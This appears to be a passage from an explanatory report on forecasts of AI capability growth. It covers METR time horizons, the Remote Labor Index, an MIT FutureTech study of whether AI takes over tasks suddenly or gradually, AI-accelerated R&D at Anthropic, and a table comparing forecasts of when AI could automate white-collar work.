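Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. Employees may be giving agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the assigned tasks may be impossible. Even so, a 27-hour horizon probably won't hold for whatever tasks an employer's staff happen to need done.

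### Faster gains on paid projects

The Remote Labor Index, the benchmark of freelance projects, shows that progress has been fast outside software too. Its best score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 41.3% in November 2026. Because a percentage cannot keep doubling, the odds of success (successes divided by failures) are a better measure of this growth. They rose from about 1 success per 39 failures to 7 per 10, a 27-fold increase in just over a year, or a doubling every 2.6 months.

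On METR's trend, the horizon would grow about 11-fold over the same period. On GPT-5's curve, that would multiply the odds of success on any given task by about seven. By this rough conversion, agents improved faster on the Index than METR's trend suggests. Better agent software and bigger budgets account for part of the gain.

If the odds kept doubling at that rate, the score would reach 90% by about September 2027. But the remaining failures may be harder to fix than the earlier ones, especially if they are concentrated in work such as 3D modelling. We can't use METR's trend to find out, because the projects' difficulty doesn't seem to come from their length.

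### Crashing waves or rising tides?

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) at MIT FutureTech ask whether AI takes over work suddenly or gradually. They describe two extremes. In a crashing wave, AI goes from nearly always failing at tasks of a certain length to nearly always succeeding within a short time. In a rising tide, it improves gradually at tasks of all lengths. A steep slope (b in the formula) produces a wave, and a shallow one produces a tide.

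The study starts from the O\*NET task lists. The researchers used GPT-4 to pick out tasks where a language model might cut the time needed by at least 10%, which excluded purely physical work. They then wrote two realistic examples of each task and had language models answer them. Workers with experience of the job said how long the task takes and rated each answer from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 means a manager would accept the answer as minimally sufficient without edits, 8 means average quality, and 9 means superior quality. The preliminary results cover more than 3,000 tasks and 17,000 ratings.

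Mertens and colleagues found something close to a rising tide, with success falling only gradually as tasks got longer. The slope was 0.31, about a sixth of GPT-5's slope on METR's tasks. Making a task ten times as long lowered a 60% success rate by only about eight percentage points. In roughly three-quarters of job families, length made no statistically clear difference. The kind of work mattered more, with average success ranging from 47% in legal work to 73% in the text-based parts of installation, maintenance and repair.

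The pace looks similar to METR's. In the second quarter of 2024, the leading models succeeded about half the time at tasks that take three to four hours. By the third quarter of 2025, they did so at tasks that take a week, which implies a doubling about every 3.8 months. GPT-5, released that quarter, had a horizon of just over two hours on METR's tasks. So the same generation of models can have a horizon of hours or a week, depending on the tasks and who grades them.

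The same doubling time raises success rates much less on the flatter curve. At this pace, the tasks AI can complete become about nine times as long in a year. For a task with a 50% success rate, that would raise the rate to 86% on GPT-5's curve but only to 57% on the flatter one. Mertens and colleagues estimate a slightly larger gain of 8 to 11 percentage points a year.

If this continues, AI would succeed at most text-based tasks 80% to 95% of the time by 2029, at the minimally sufficient standard. Mertens and colleagues call this an upper bound, because it assumes that AI keeps improving as fast as it has over the past two years. They expect near-perfect success to take several more years. But if failures halve every 2.4 to 3.2 years, as they estimate, going from the 65% success rate they found for late 2025 to 99% would take 12 to 16 years, until about 2038 to 2042.

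The curve may be steeper than it looks. The task lengths are workers' estimates, not timings, and random errors in them would weaken the measured relationship between length and success. The models also had to produce text from a written description. A report might take a person two weeks mostly because of the interviews and meetings behind it. If the prompt already contains what those established, the AI has a much shorter task.

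The Remote Labor Index fits neither picture well. Project length made little difference to scores, as in a rising tide, but scores jumped within months, as in a crashing wave. So a flat curve doesn't guarantee slow progress.

Mertens and colleagues argue that a rising tide, in which AI improves gradually, gives workers more warning. That seems right for what AI can do, but jobs may still disappear suddenly. An employer could keep someone to check an agent's work while the agent's success rate rises from 80% to 95%, then stop checking and cut the job within a month.

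### AI that helps build better AI

Progress could speed up if AI takes over more of the research that produces better models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this using internal data. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI and observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

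Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Naam thinks this secrecy is irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress.

AI already helps to build the models that METR tests, so the doubling time of 3.6 months includes some of the acceleration. This assessment therefore doesn't justify doubling the pace of METR's trend. Only a further speed-up would bring the dates forward. If the doubling time fell to 1.8 months from now on, agents would reach year-long software tasks in about 11 months instead of 22.

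Faster AI research probably helps least with work that is hard to grade. A company can test many ways of training a coding model because a program can score every attempt. But someone has to wait and see whether suppliers stay to learn whether an agent handles them well. More AI researchers could invent better training methods for such work, but they can't shorten the wait for business results.

Computing power could also become a limit. *METR Time Horizons*, written in early 2026, attributes the recent fast pace to reinforcement learning, in which developers train models by rewarding success. It predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizeable part of the computing budget. For example, a developer that raises the share from 1% to 50% gets 50 times as much of this training from the same total budget, but the next increase can at most double it, and after that the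 total budget has to grow. *METR Time Horizons* estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year. METR's November figure is the same, so the slowdown has not shown up yet.

### Comparing the forecasts

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) contains some of the detailed forecasts with the fastest AI progress. Its authors, who belong to the forecasting group AI Futures Project, expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027. By then, roughly, a company would rather rely solely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

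Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI has sped up progress to about 1.7 times the rate it would otherwise have. Even in the most aggressive version of their model, a speedup this large by November had less than a 4% chance. They then used several methods to estimate when the superhuman researcher would arrive. Extrapolating from employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028, and extrapolating from Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks it has automated gave late 2027. The agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because most rely on METR's assessment or other data from inside AI companies.

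| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Ho, Epoch AI | AI can do three particular tasks from Ho's job | 50% chance by early 2029 |
| Mertens and colleagues | AI succeeds at most text-based tasks 80–95% of the time, at a minimally sufficient standard | By 2029, if the trend continues |
| Lifland and colleagues | A company would prefer AI alone to the best human researchers without AI | Probably in 2027 |
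| Lifland and colleagues | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050, if it happens this century |
| The institute's superforecasters | The same | Median of 2047, on the same condition |

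Different definitions explain some of the spread. Ho forecast only three tasks and expected to keep his job after AI could do them, so his date of 2029 is compatible with the expert panel's 2050. Mertens and colleagues' projection allows failures on up to a fifth of attempts and doesn't cover the work between tasks. The earlier survey of AI researchers showed how much wording can matter, since the answers to its questions about tasks and about occupations were 69 years apart.

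But the widest gap in the table is mostly a real disagreement. Lifland and colleagues' AI that can automate all white-collar work is close to what the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about, and it must meet a higher quality standard, beating top experts and not just people at the 90th percentile. Yet they give it roughly even odds of arriving before 2028, about two decades before the panel's median dates. The panel's wording requires success in every occupation, while their "virtually all tasks" permits a few exceptions. That could explain some of the gap, but probably not 20 years.

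Timing explains a little more. The institute published its panel's answers in June, five months before METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues updated their forecasts in November, and all of them now think a superhuman AI researcher is likely in 2027. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of them gave even odds of one before 2029. The panel might also give earlier dates today. But Lifland and colleagues moved their dates this much after one heavily redacted report, and they could move them back after the next.

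The remaining disagreement is about whether progress in AI research will carry over to the rest of office work. Lifland and colleagues expect automated researchers to improve AI so quickly that it masters other white-collar work soon afterwards. Someone who doubts this can accept METR's trend on software and still expect slow progress on judgement, unwritten knowledge and dealing with people.

None of these events is an employer replacing its staff. Mertens and colleagues say adoption could take substantially longer than the improvements they project. Lifland and colleagues' forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. Their forecasts will soon be easy to check. If leading AI companies still depend on human researchers at the end of 2028, the fast forecasts will have been wrong about the occupation where the forecasters expected AI to succeed first.
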